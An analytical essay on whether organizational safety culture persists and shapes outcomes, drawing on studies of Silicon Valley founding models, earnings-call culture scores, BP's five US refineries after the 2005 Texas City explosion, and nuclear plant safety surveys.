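Researchers could instead count more frequent events that are supposed to precede disasters, such as small leaks or alarms that staff ignore. That would make a trial feasible, but its value would depend on whether those events become more or less common as disasters do. Hopkins's drilling crews learned to protect their fingers without getting much better at preventing blowouts, so researchers who counted hand injuries would have judged their culture a success.

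## How does a founding culture survive staff turnover?

Experiments lasting hours or months can't show whether a culture endures, so the evidence comes from researchers who followed real firms for years. In a sample of young Silicon Valley firms, 13% of employees left in an average year. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) calculated in *Labor Pains* that at this rate, 57% of the original employees would remain after four years and 43% after six. If 26% left each year, only 16% would remain after six years. If a culture outlives most of the people who started it, newcomers must be bringing it or learning it.

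The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organizations keep features of the society that produced them. According to Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations*, he thought these features often persist despite efforts to change them. Researchers now call this lasting effect of founding conditions imprinting. Stinchcombe wrote about whole types of organization, but others have since applied the idea to single firms and their founders.

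### What the founders had in mind

In 1994, at Stanford, the sociologists James Baron and Michael Hannan began a study of Silicon Valley firms. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan 1996) described 100 firms in their first decade, and the sample later grew to more than 170. Interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether they had started it with an organizational model in mind, and asked the current chief executive about the present model. The answers differed on why employees would stay, how the firm would choose them and how it would coordinate their work, and five of the 36 possible combinations stood out.

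| Model | Why people stay | Whom the firm hires | What coordinates the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | challenging work | people with long-term potential | professional norms |
| Engineering | challenging work | people with the right skills | colleagues |
| Commitment | a sense of belonging | people who fit in | colleagues |
| Bureaucracy | challenging work | people with the right skills | formal procedures |
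| Autocracy | money | people with the right skills | the boss |

These models combine culture with formal procedures, which are part of structure, and pay, which is an incentive. The study therefore tests whether a founding design lasts, not whether culture lasts on its own.

Some of the founding culture lasted. The founder's model predicted how large a firm's administration was years later, while the current chief executive's model did not. This also makes it less likely that founders had adjusted their memories to fit what their firms had become, since the current chief executive's answers should then have matched the present best.

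But leaders' ideas changed often. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) reports on 86 firms whose founders had one of the five models. At 46 of them, the chief executive at the time of the interview had the same model. Where a founder was still chief executive, 64% of firms had kept all three elements of the original model, compared with 24% where someone else had taken over. The researchers interviewed leaders rather than staff, so we don't know how many employees went along with the new ideas.

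Changing the model seems to have harmed firms. Hannan and colleagues followed 154 firms until June 2001, and 28 of them failed. At any given time, a firm that had changed its model was about three times as likely to fail as a similar firm that hadn't. Hiring an outsider as chief executive without changing the model made no appreciable difference. Among 42 firms that went public, those that had changed their model also grew in market value about 5% a month more slowly, or 3% more slowly if they had also brought in an outsider. Over three years, a 5% monthly gap would leave the unchanged firm worth nearly six times as much (1.05³⁶). I wouldn't rely much on the size of that estimate, because it comes from a few dozen technology stocks during a boom and a crash.

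Employee turnover also rose when the model changed, and Baron and colleagues found that the departures were concentrated among the longest-serving staff. Those employees had joined under the old model and may have seen the change as a broken promise.

Financial trouble could explain some of this, because it can cause a firm both to change its model and to fail. Stanford GSB (2007) reports that firms sometimes tightened control under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short, and quotes Hannan as saying that such changes are frequently a way to cut costs. The researchers controlled for revenue, but a firm with healthy revenue can still run out of cash. These cases also show firms changing their founding models when incentives favored it.

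### Like hires like

Founders can influence a firm long after they stop interviewing applicants. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that an organization's behaviour depends fundamentally on the attributes of its people. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarizes the cycle he proposed. People apply to organizations where they expect to find others like themselves (attraction), the organization hires applicants who resemble its current staff (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition).

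Suppose a chemical plant is known for stopping work whenever a reading looks odd. Cautious engineers apply, and cautious managers favor them in interviews. An impatient engineer who is hired anyway gets frustrated and resigns within a year. The plant stays cautious without anyone planning it, much as in Van den Steen's theory of shared beliefs.

A small invented model shows how much this matters. Let g be the gap, in percentage points, between the share of cautious people at the plant and their share in the job market. Let q be yearly turnover, and let k measure how closely newcomers resemble the staff they join. If k is 0, they are a random sample of the job market, and if k is 1, they have the same mix of attitudes as existing staff. After t years:

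g_t = g₀ × [1 − q(1 − k)]ᵗ

Suppose 90% of the founding staff are cautious, compared with 50% of the job market, so g₀ is 40. After ten years, the share of cautious staff is:

| Yearly turnover | Random hiring (k = 0) | Selective hiring (k = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 60% | 81% |
| 26% | 52% | 73% |

At 26% turnover, about 95% of the founding staff have left after ten years. If the plant hires at random, its staff are by then almost indistinguishable from the people in the job market, but if it hires selectively, nearly three quarters of them are still cautious. Rapid growth has a similar effect because it also fills a firm with newcomers.

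The evidence that people sort themselves this neatly is mixed. In an experiment described in *Do People Make the Place?*, subjects chose between job offers from two organizations. The two groups differed in their need for achievement, but not in any of the other needs the researchers measured.

### Twenty years of earnings calls

In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested persistence on a much larger scale, using culture scores built from earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with stock analysts. An earlier team that also included Kai Li had applied machine learning to 200,000 transcripts, according to UBC Sauder, Li's business school. The team compiled a dictionary of words associated with innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork, then measured how much of this language came up in the question-and-answer part of each call. A firm's score is the sum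 for the five values.

Li and colleagues had 55,377 yearly scores for 6,917 companies from 2002 to 2021. Each year they sorted the companies by score into four equal groups and followed each group for ten years. Over those ten years, the top group's average score fell from 23.0 to 20.1 while the bottom group's rose from 8.8 to 12.0, so slightly more than half of the gap remained.

The researchers also divided the variation in 2,587 companies' scores among firms, chief executives and years. Their model explained about three quarters of the variation. Of that explained portion, permanent differences between firms accounted for 86%, chief executives for 13% and years for 1%. Most chief executives in the data had led only one firm, which makes their influence hard to separate from the firm's, so Li and colleagues repeated the analysis for 122 firms linked by chief executives who had moved between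 them. The firms' share rose to 95%, and the chief executives' share fell to 1%.

To see whether early culture predicts later culture, they took each firm's score in the year it floated on the stock market and estimated, in simplified form:

Culture_it = α + γ₁·Initial_i + γ₂·Initial_i × ln(age_it) + controls + error

Initial is the score at flotation, and age is the number of years since then. The coefficient γ₁ measures how strongly the initial score predicts later ones, and a negative γ₂ means its influence fades. Among 1,236 firms, after controls for industry, year and the firm's finances, a score one standard deviation higher at flotation was associated with later scores 0.45 standard deviations higher, with no clear sign of fading.

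Li and colleagues calculate, using a version without controls, that the initial score's influence would take about 150 years to halve. That figure extrapolates far beyond their 20 years of data, and it partly reflects founders who were still around. When they left out cases where the founder was still chief executive or on the board, the initial score still predicted later ones, but its influence faded, with a half-life of about 38 years by the same calculation. Flotation is also late to measure a founding culture, since the median firm was already nine years old, but the link held among firms that floated within ten years of founding.

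Li and colleagues also tracked the scores after major events, which comes closer to testing durability. The scores did not change significantly after 799 large acquisitions or 190 accounting frauds, and they stayed fairly stable through financial distress. After a change of chief executive, they rose briefly, then returned to their old level within a few years. Even when the previous chief executive had left because of poor performance, the shift reversed in the third year. Employee reviews from 374 firms showed no significant change after the firms went public, although going public exposes managers to the kind of earnings pressure that Caskey and Ozel linked to injuries.

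"No significant change" can also mean that the data were too noisy to detect one. For example, scores dropped markedly around the time of 217 bankruptcies, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

Large, lasting shifts were rare. Over the 20 years, Li and colleagues counted 59 upward and 57 downward shifts among companies in the S&P 1500 index. They counted a shift only if a firm moved at least a quarter of the way through the rankings and stayed there for at least three years. These shifts seemed to accompany broader changes in a firm's organization or environment, as Hopkins would expect.

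### Is it really culture?

Executives on an earnings call are trying to make a good impression, and Lin (2026), in comments on *Set in Stone*, questions whether what they say matches what their firms do. Lin also suggests that the scores may reflect a lasting business model or the constraints of an industry. A bank's executives, for example, might sound cautious for decades because the law requires caution.

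Industry, year and firm characteristics such as size and debt together account for 32% of the variation in scores, so industry doesn't explain most of the differences. But Li and colleagues used only 38 broad industry groups and had no data on reporting lines or bonus plans. The firm effect includes everything about a company that stays the same, so a bonus formula that hadn't changed since 2002 would count towards the 86%, as would a habit of coaching executives to say "teamwork". The same method attributes 89% of the explained variation in debt levels to permanent differences between firms, and debt levels aren't a measure of culture. The 86% figure therefore shows that firms differ in lasting ways, but not how much of the difference is cultural.

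Employee reviews are a useful check because executives don't write them. Using about four million Glassdoor reviews, Li and colleagues again found large permanent differences between firms. But the link between culture at flotation and later culture was much weaker, with a coefficient of 0.107 rather than 0.467, and it narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. Reviews may be a noisier measure. Different groups' assessments of a firm's culture also diverge in line with their roles and economic incentives, as Li, Mai and colleagues found in *Dissecting Corporate Culture Using Generative AI*.

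The five values do not include safety. The score is their sum, so a firm whose executives talk constantly about innovation can score as highly as one whose executives talk about integrity.

### Misfits, founders and surnames

*Set in Stone* also offers evidence for Schneider's cycle. Li and colleagues estimated chief executives' discomfort with uncertainty by matching their surnames to countries of ancestry, and those countries to scores on a national index. They studied 1,952 cases in which a chief executive had died, fallen ill or retired, and assumed that the departing executive had suited the firm. They sorted the old and new chief executives into quartiles on the index. For each quartile of difference between the two, the new one was about two percentage points more likely to leave within three years.

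A surname is a very rough guide to attitudes to risk, so the real effect of a mismatch could be larger. But there was little sign of matching at hiring, since a firm's culture score explained less than 1% of the variation in its new chief executives' estimated attitudes to risk.

The researchers found a similar pattern among 1.8 million immigrant employees, who were less likely to leave when the average values of their home country resembled their employer's. Country averages are also a crude proxy for a person's own values, because they measure concern for quality partly by how many of the person's compatriots think that people who don't work turn lazy.

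Founders' backgrounds also predicted culture. Firms scored lower if their founder turned 24, and so presumably started work, during a recession. Li and colleagues also report higher scores where the founder grew up in a racially diverse county, but this result needs checking. They define diversity as one minus an index of concentration across five racial groups. With five groups, that index can't fall below 0.2, so diversity can't exceed 0.8, yet they report an average of 0.859. If they accidentally used the concentration index itself, the finding would be the reverse of what they report.

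Two earlier studies, which Li and colleagues summarize, also inferred culture from the backgrounds of a firm's insiders. Liu (2016) built a measure of "corruption culture" and found more misconduct at firms that scored higher on it. Liu's evidence suggests that these firms select people who are comfortable with misconduct and also influence those who join. Pan, Siegel and Wang (2017) found that a firm's leaders tend to share an attitude to risk, and traced this to the founders' preferences and the later choice of like-minded executives.

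Liu's study is more relevant to safety than the earnings calls because it connects culture to harmful conduct. But both studies measure a firm's culture by who works there, so they can't distinguish shared norms from similar individuals. Li and colleagues tried a measure like Pan's and found that the first recorded average for executives and directors predicted later averages, but the first chief executive's score didn't predict later chief executives' scores. This is consistent with a group that reproduces itself, though some of the same people were presumably still in their jobs.

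### Past structure and present structure

In the engineers' game, a habit of reporting could outlast the reward that created it. A sceptic could correctly say that structure and incentives explain such a habit, but only past structure and incentives do.

Imprinting supports the claim that culture is independent of present structure, meaning that two firms with the same structure today can have different cultures. A stronger claim is that culture is also independent of all past structure, so that cultures can differ even between firms that have always had the same structure. This is nearly impossible to test on real firms, because no two have the same history. Weber and Camerer's student pairs come closest, since they had the same roles, task and pay from the start and still developed different vocabularies. The recession finding would also support the stronger claim if it holds up, because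 the founder's first job usually came before the firm had any structure.

A founding culture can also shape a firm's later structure. At the Silicon Valley firms, a founder's ideas predicted the size of the administration years later. A researcher who compares only firms with similar administrations may therefore miss some of the influence of their founders' beliefs.

For a regulator comparing two plants, such as the invented North and South, it is enough that culture has an effect independent of their present structure. The regulator should still ask about previous owners and abandoned pay schemes, because these may explain a habit that the current rules don't. Similarly, a manager who takes over an old plant should expect a new reporting line to change habits slowly and perhaps to drive out some of the longest-serving staff.

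Past structure matters most to someone opening a new plant, because later managers will inherit the plant's first rules and hires. Hopkins's advice to start with structure is sound for that founder, even if the resulting culture outlasts the structure.

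## Why did BP's five US refineries differ under one owner?

If a culture can outlast its founders, it may also outlast a change of owner. When one company buys several plants, they all come under the same executives and bonus system, so any remaining differences need another explanation. BP's five American refineries are unusually well documented because an explosion at one led to a survey of all five.

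The explosion at Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) spent two years investigating it. Workers were restarting a unit that boosts the octane of gasoline. A valve that should have let liquid drain from a tower stayed shut for over three hours, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels"* (2007). A faulty gauge showed the liquid below nine feet and falling while it actually rose to 158 feet. The liquid overflowed into a drum that vented straight into the air, and about 7,600 gallons shot out in under two minutes. An idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. Everyone who died was in or near work trailers, which stood as close as 121 feet to the drum.

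The liquid level in the tower had been abnormally high in almost every startup of the unit since 2000, and BP hadn't investigated any of those startups. People at the refinery had grown used to the high levels, much as NASA had grown used to foam falling off the space shuttle.

### Five refineries and three previous owners

BP took over the Toledo refinery, in Ohio, from Standard Oil of Ohio (Sohio) in 1987. It acquired Whiting, in Indiana, and Texas City when it merged with Amoco in 1998. Carson, in southern California, and Cherry Point, in Washington state, came with the ARCO merger in 2000.

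After the explosion, the CSB urged BP to commission an independent review of its safety culture. The result was the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker. The Panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, and its consultants checked maintenance and testing. In May 2006 it surveyed employees and contractors about process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions rather than slips and falls. Of the 10,298 people surveyed, 72% answered. The table gives the percentage of favourable answers among employees who worked close to the hazards.

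| Refinery | Previous owner | Site encourages raising process safety concerns | Workers bother to report minor incidents | Short-term financial goals don't compromise safety improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | ARCO | 95% | 77% | 83% |
| Whiting | Amoco | 87% | 62% | 69% |
| Carson | ARCO | 86% | 54% | 80% |
| Texas City | Amoco | 72% | 47% | 56% |
| Toledo | Sohio | 67% | 56% | 54% |

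The Panel "struggled to detect any common safety culture" and concluded that each refinery had its own. Little besides the signs and logos suggested that one company owned them all.

At Cherry Point, people described the workforce as a family. Most lived in the same remote community, and many had helped build the plant. A safety committee of 60 volunteers, including managers, hourly workers and contractors, met for a full day every month and had a budget of $750,000. At Toledo, some people called relations between the union and management toxic, and 52% of operators said they couldn't challenge refinery management on process safety without fear of the consequences. At Texas City, many operators still blamed safety problems on Amoco's 1985 decision to abolish the union job of chief operator.

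But the Panel also found serious lapses at all five sites. At Whiting, the Panel's consultants discovered a pressure build-up that could have stopped a tower's relief valves from working. Operators had recorded the abnormal readings every quarter for two years. Cherry Point had gone longer between relief valve tests than its own procedure allowed. Some of its managers quickly rejected the consultants' criticism, although BP's auditors had raised similar concerns in 2002. The Panel worried that a good reputation had made Cherry Point overconfident.

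Operators and maintenance workers at Cherry Point did the least overtime of the five refineries. But 72% of its hourly workers, the highest share at any of the five, said that people felt pressure to work considerable overtime out of loyalty to their units.

### Did better answers go with fewer accidents?

The survey measured perceptions, and the Panel warned against treating them as facts. The Panel also published BP's counts of major incidents, a category that covered deaths, multiple serious injuries, large financial losses, certain large releases into the environment and serious trouble with regulators. The last column below shows each count divided by the refinery's size.

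| Refinery | Capacity, barrels a day | Major incidents, 2000–2005 | Incidents per 100,000 barrels of daily capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 244,000 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Carson | 280,000 | 6 | 2.1 |
| Texas City | 470,000 | 14 | 3.0 |
| Toledo | 150,000 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Whiting | 400,000 | 18 | 4.5 |

Cherry Point's record is probably not just luck. It had 15.8% of the total capacity, so if the 45 incidents had fallen at random in proportion to capacity, we would expect it to have had about seven. The chance of its having one or none would have been:

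(1 − 0.158)⁴⁵ + 45 × 0.158 × (1 − 0.158)⁴⁴ ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%

But Cherry Point was also a simpler refinery, with 12 main processing units compared with at least 28 at Carson and 33 at Texas City. It had about 0.08 incidents per unit, compared with 0.21 at Carson and 0.42 at Texas City. Cherry Point still has the lowest rate, but the gap with Carson shrinks from about fivefold to two and a half times, and with only seven incidents between the two refineries, that could easily be chance.

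Whiting doesn't fit the pattern. Its workers were the second most likely to say that the site encouraged them to raise concerns, yet it had the worst incident rate. It was the oldest of the five refineries, opened in 1890, and in its 2005 business plan it blamed past spending cuts for the state of its equipment. Workers can report a corroded pipe, but the refinery can't replace it without money. Whiting may also have improved between the 18 incidents and the survey, since it had no major incidents in 2005 and its staff thought the culture was getting better.

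Leak counts fit the survey results better. Texas City recorded 607 leaks in 2004. Toledo, the smallest refinery, recorded 99 in 2005, more than five times as many as any of Carson, Cherry Point or Whiting.

Other figures depend too heavily on how much each refinery's staff report. Cherry Point reported an average of 295 near misses a year, while Carson, a larger refinery, reported 36 and Toledo 48. Cherry Point's staff probably reported a larger share of their near misses, since it's hard to believe they had eight times as many as Carson. A regulator who took near misses as a sign of danger would therefore have ranked Cherry Point as more dangerous than Toledo.

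Records of overdue inspections have the opposite problem. BP's data show none at Cherry Point in 2002, but BP's auditors found 207 overdue valves, tanks and vessels there that year. Carson reported 1,099 overdue inspections in 2002, despite its good survey answers.

Cherry Point did best on both the culture survey and the safety outcomes, so the outcome data support a link between culture and safety at the top of the ranking, but they don't justify using the survey to rank the other four refineries.

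### How alike were the refineries?

All five plant managers answered to the same executives and worked under the same system of annual performance contracts, but the refineries were otherwise poorly matched.

The five refineries had different budget histories. Amoco and then BP cut maintenance spending at Texas City by 41% between 1992 and 1999. According to the CSB, BP's chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending across its refineries in 1999, shortly after the Amoco merger. BP acquired Carson and Cherry Point, the two refineries with the best reputations, the following year, so the cut seems not to have applied to them.

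Answers about short-term financial goals split by when BP acquired the refinery. At the two former ARCO refineries, 80% and 83% said that such goals didn't compromise safety, compared with 54% to 69% at the three that BP already owned in 1999. Employees who said that money came first may have been describing their refinery's budget rather than its culture.

The answers about raising concerns are harder to explain this way. Whiting scored about the same as Carson and 15 points higher than Texas City, although Whiting and Texas City had both belonged to Amoco and been through BP's cut. The gap between Whiting and Texas City is better evidence of a local culture than the gap between Cherry Point and Toledo, which differed in almost everything.

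Texas City changed plant managers more often than BP's other four refineries. It had nine between 1997 and 2006, including five from 2001 to 2003, while Whiting and Toledo had five each, Carson four and Cherry Point two. In Gibbons and Henderson's model of promises at work, a supervisor who expects to leave soon has less reason to keep promises. A Texas City operator who heard a new manager promise not to punish bad news could reasonably have waited to see whether that manager would last the year before relying on it. The plant's troubles may also have caused the turnover, since a company is more likely to replace the managers of a troubled plant.

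Cherry Point had further advantages. It was the newest of the five, and many of its workers thought it offered the best jobs in the area. It was also the only one without a union, though the Panel doubted that this mattered. The Panel thought trust between workers and managers was more important, and Carson had both a union and good relations with it. Carson was also subject to inspections by various agencies, which could happen almost any day. Many employees thought this made the refinery safer, and if they were right, some of Carson's good conduct came from an incentive that the other sites lacked.

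Hindsight seems unlikely to explain all of the low survey scores. The survey took place 14 months after the explosion, which may have coloured the answers at Texas City, but Toledo had no such explosion and scored lowest on two of the three questions. Both sites also showed signs of safety problems before the explosion. In June 2004 a consultant wrote that safety "as a value, does not exist" throughout Toledo's leadership and organization. At Texas City, an earlier survey, reported in January 2005, described "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and the site's safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that the site would kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

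### Carson's short inheritance

Carson's history complicates the idea that ARCO had a good safety culture and passed it on. Many of the people the Panel interviewed there said the refinery had a poor safety culture for most of the 1990s, when ARCO owned it. After three serious process safety incidents in 1998, the plant manager, Mike Hoffman, made it clear that he wouldn't tolerate another, told staff that anyone could report a concern without fear of reprisal, and got money from ARCO to fix the problems. Many interviewees credited him with turning the culture round, and many said it was already good when BP took over.

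The culture that BP inherited at Carson was therefore about two years old. This supports Hopkins's view that leaders can change habits quickly when they back their words with money and consequences. There is also some evidence that the new habits were durable, because they survived a change of owner and were still there six years later. The evidence would be stronger if someone had surveyed Carson in 1997 and 2000 instead of asking people to remember.

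By 2006 Hoffman was in charge of refining for the whole of BP, and the five refineries still had five different cultures.

### What BP rewarded and what it left alone

Hopkins and the CSB put much of the blame for Texas City on decisions above the refinery. After the 1999 cut, the refinery reduced the number of control board operators in the area of the unit that later exploded from two to one. In 2003 it gave the remaining operator a third unit to watch. Cost was also one reason it kept the venting drum instead of installing a flare to burn off the vapour, which the CSB thought would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. In 2004 executives asked the refineries for another 25% cut. (The Panel describes this one as a cut in capital spending, and says it found too little information to decide whether BP had ever knowingly withheld money from safety.)

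The CSB didn't treat these decisions as an alternative explanation to culture. Dittrick (2007), in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, reports that the CSB used the phrase "broken safety culture" about the whole company, and that BP disagreed with parts of the report without saying which.

Performance contracts, which largely determined annual bonuses, pushed managers the same way. They set targets for profit, production, environmental performance and injury rates, but none for process safety. The Panel reports that, according to at least one senior manager, progress towards the 25% cut was then a milestone in every plant manager's contract.

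BP took its falling injury rate as a sign that its refineries were safe, but Hopkins and Maslen point out that workplace injuries and explosions come from different hazards. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, the Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA had also paid less attention to process safety because it focused on workplaces with high injury rates.

Because BP applied these incentives everywhere, they can help explain the failings all five refineries shared, but not why the refineries differed. Hopkins's other point, about decentralization, is more useful. Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion* gives his rule of thumb that a company centralizes what it cares about, as McDonald's does with quality control. BP set financial targets at the top and left process safety largely to each plant. Its chief executive, John Browne, wanted plant managers to be "entrepreneurs, not bureaucrats".

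A company that leaves process safety to its plants will get whatever habits each plant already has. BP's structure was therefore a moderator, because it determined how much difference a local culture could make. Tighter central control might have narrowed the gap between Cherry Point and Toledo, but it might have done so by making Cherry Point less safe. Many people there feared that company-wide directives would damage safety at the refinery, which was a reasonable fear given what BP was rewarding at the time.

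But decentralization doesn't explain why Cherry Point used its freedom to set up a safety committee while people at Toledo were afraid to challenge their managers. To explain that difference, we need the local history, including who ran each refinery, what they promised and whether they kept their promises.

### Texas City's restart and Toledo's fire

BP shut Texas City down completely in September 2005, ahead of Hurricane Rita, and began restarting it in March 2006. This time, managers said no unit would start until engineers had inspected every vessel, tank and piece of equipment in it, and that anyone could delay a startup over a safety concern. BP also promised to spend $1 billion there over five years. Managers told the Panel that the culture had shifted noticeably within a few months, and described startups the refinery had delayed over fairly minor problems.

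This again seems to fit Hopkins's theory. But the Panel's staff had interviewed the hourly workers before the restart began, so the accounts of rapid change come mainly from managers. In the May 2006 survey, Texas City still scored below the five-refinery average on 62 of 65 questions. One senior manager thought that if the effort stopped, the old culture would be more prevalent again within six months. If so, the new habits still depended on the attention and money that had produced them.

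On 20 September 2022, naphtha, a flammable liquid, escaped and caught fire at the Toledo refinery, killing two workers. BP still operated the refinery, by then as a joint venture. According to the CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025), the board's report on the fire listed Texas City among several earlier accidents that investigators had already examined publicly.

The fire is weak evidence that the Panel had been right about Toledo. It happened 16 years after the survey, and many of the people who answered must have left by then. It was also a single accident. Even if all five refineries had been equally dangerous, a fatal fire at one of them would have had a one in five chance of happening at Toledo. A better case for a lasting culture would need to show that the fears and grievances of 2006 persisted in 2022 and affected what people did on the day of the fire.

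Changes of ownership offer another test. BP sold Texas City and Carson to different companies in 2013, and its share of Toledo in 2023. If Carson's culture depended on the refinery rather than its owner, it should have survived the 2013 sale, as it did the earlier one. Asking workers there the Panel's 65 questions again would be a good way to check.

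## Why do nuclear plants under one regulator differ in safety?

American nuclear plants have many owners, but they are otherwise easier to compare than BP's refineries, which shared an owner but differed in age, complexity and past budgets. A single federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses and inspects all the nuclear plants. They use only two basic types of reactor, both cooled by ordinary water, which stays liquid under high pressure in about two thirds of them and boils in the rest. Operators must report emergency shutdowns and many equipment failures, and the NRC publishes the reports.

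The NRC also leaves room for plants to develop different cultures. Its 2011 policy statement urges owners to maintain a positive safety culture but doesn't require one, which Lochbaum criticized in *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014).

### How far apart are the plants?

Official performance ratings differ little among U.S. nuclear plants. For 2025, the NRC (2026) placed 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the best of five performance categories and the other five in the second-best.

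Reactors differ more in their unplanned shutdowns. A scram is an immediate shutdown of a reactor, usually in response to something unexpected. An unofficial count from NRC reports, NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, lists 771 at 103 reactors between January 2011 and July 2026. That is an average of 7.5 per reactor, or about one every two years, but one reactor had 29. If scrams happened independently and at the same average rate at every reactor, the chance of a given reactor having 29 or more would be about two in a billion. So luck doesn't explain that reactor's total, but something other than culture might, such as an unreliable pump that caused several scrams.

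Failures of safety equipment are harder to compare across plants. The NRC tracks accident precursors, events that bring a reactor measurably closer to an accident, such as the loss of a backup system. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the yearly number of precursors has fallen by about 60% since 2000, and scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) have roughly halved. The agency credits better maintenance and extra equipment, among other things, but warns that the precursor trend doesn't measure any one reactor's performance. Precursors are now too rare to do so, and some have little to do with management. For example, Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024) found that plants differ in how often bad weather cuts off their outside power.

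Inspection findings are much more common, but they depend partly on the inspector. The table compares yearly averages per reactor for violations and findings of low significance. The older figures come from a CBS News report on an analysis by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The newer ones come from the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) and stop at 2024 because a government shutdown interrupted inspections in 2025.

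| NRC region | Minor violations per reactor per year, 2000–2012 | Minor findings per reactor, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Northeast | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Midwest | 10.1 | 5.0 |
| West | 11.8 | 8.3 |

Plants in the West are unlikely to be more than twice as careless as plants in the Southeast. According to the GAO, the NRC's own analysis confirmed that its regional offices applied some of the guidance differently.

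Comparing plants within a region avoids that problem, but differences in the number of reactors per site can still distort the comparison. From 2000 to 2012, the Cooper plant in Nebraska had 363 minor violations, more than twice the average for a reactor in the West. The next four plants in the ranking were Wolf Creek, Kewaunee, Perry and River Bend, and all five had a single reactor. The NRC plans its inspections by site, so inspectors probably spent more hours on each of these reactors than on one that shared a site with others.

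Serious findings involve more review and less personal judgement, but the NRC issued only five nationwide in 2024. A ranking of plants based on so few would mostly reflect chance.

### A survey at 63 sites

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared the plants' records with their workers' views. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body, which owned the survey data. Between June and August 2010, 2,876 people at 63 sites, 97% of those then operating, answered questions such as whether they felt able to admit a mistake. The final score used 60 questions, each on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.61, between "somewhat agree" and "agree" with favourable statements about the plant.

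The sites differed only slightly. A calculation from the study's statistics suggests that only about 6% of the variation in individual scores was between sites, and the rest was among people at the same site. With about 46 answers per site, these differences were still large enough to tell many of the sites apart.

The next table shows correlations between the overall culture score and several performance measures. A negative number means that sites with better scores had fewer problems. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

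| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | (−0.22) |
| Impurities in the plant's water systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Safety complaints from staff to the NRC | (−0.21) | −0.36 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | (−0.11) | −0.31 |
| Level of NRC oversight | (−0.23) | −0.30 |
| Workplace injuries | (0.01) | (−0.25) |

Morrow and colleagues compared the overall culture score with 11 measures in each of the two years. Of the 22 correlations, 13 were significant, when chance alone would produce about one, so the results were clearly not all due to chance. But the links are modest. The correlation of −0.37 between culture scores and scrams means that they shared about 14% of their variation (0.37 squared).

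Injuries were the only measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year. This fits Hopkins's point that preventing falls is a different job from preventing explosions, and suggests that a regulator can't use a plant's injury rate to judge its nuclear safety culture.

The survey began in June 2010, so the 2010 records include months of events that workers already knew about. After three scrams in the spring, people may well think less of their plant's culture. Scrams in 2011 can't have influenced answers in 2010, so the second column is more useful for deciding what caused what. But a plant with an old, unreliable pump could have scrams in both years, and the 2010 scrams might have led its workers to rate its culture poorly.

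One way to deal with this is to ask whether culture predicts scrams in 2011 among sites that had the same record in 2010. Let C be the culture score, S₁₀ and S₁₁ the scram rates in the two years, and r the correlation between any two of them. The correlation between C and S₁₁, after allowing for S₁₀, is:

[r(C,S₁₁) − r(C,S₁₀) × r(S₁₀,S₁₁)] / √{[1 − r(C,S₁₀)²] × [1 − r(S₁₀,S₁₁)²]}

The paper doesn't give r(S₁₀,S₁₁). If it was 0.3, the result is −0.18, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 63 sites. For water chemistry, the same formula gives −0.37 or stronger, however much the impurities persisted from one year to the next. So there is some evidence that culture scores predict how well a plant will maintain its water systems, and rather less that they predict scrams.

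Even the chemistry result doesn't establish a cause. The correlations don't adjust for the reactor's age, type or owner, and an owner who spends more on maintenance might get both purer water and happier workers. Morrow and colleagues say that one survey can't support causal conclusions. Some of the correlations were also unstable. Sites whose staff praised the training tended to have fewer scrams in 2010 (a correlation of −0.46), but the link almost disappeared in 2011 (−0.09).

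### When every day of running earns money

Changes in the ownership of American reactors offer a test of whether incentives affect safety. Utilities traditionally sold electricity at prices that state regulators set to cover their costs. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) explains that a utility's profit under this system depends on how much capital it has prudently invested, rather than on how efficiently it runs its plants. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. The new owners earned the market price for the electricity they generated and nothing when a reactor was shut down.

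A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day. Some policymakers feared that owners with that much at stake would put off repairs, while others expected them to manage their plants better.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same years at the reactors they kept. Her measures included fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved, even though the reactors generated more electricity. Benson reports that Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had already found large gains in output at the sold plants. Efficiency rose by about 10%, mainly because the reactors spent less time shut down.

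This seems to contradict the studies that linked pressure for profit to more injuries. Hausman's explanation, in the general-interest article *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), is that managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid safety incidents, because a fault that shuts down the reactor also stops the plant's income.

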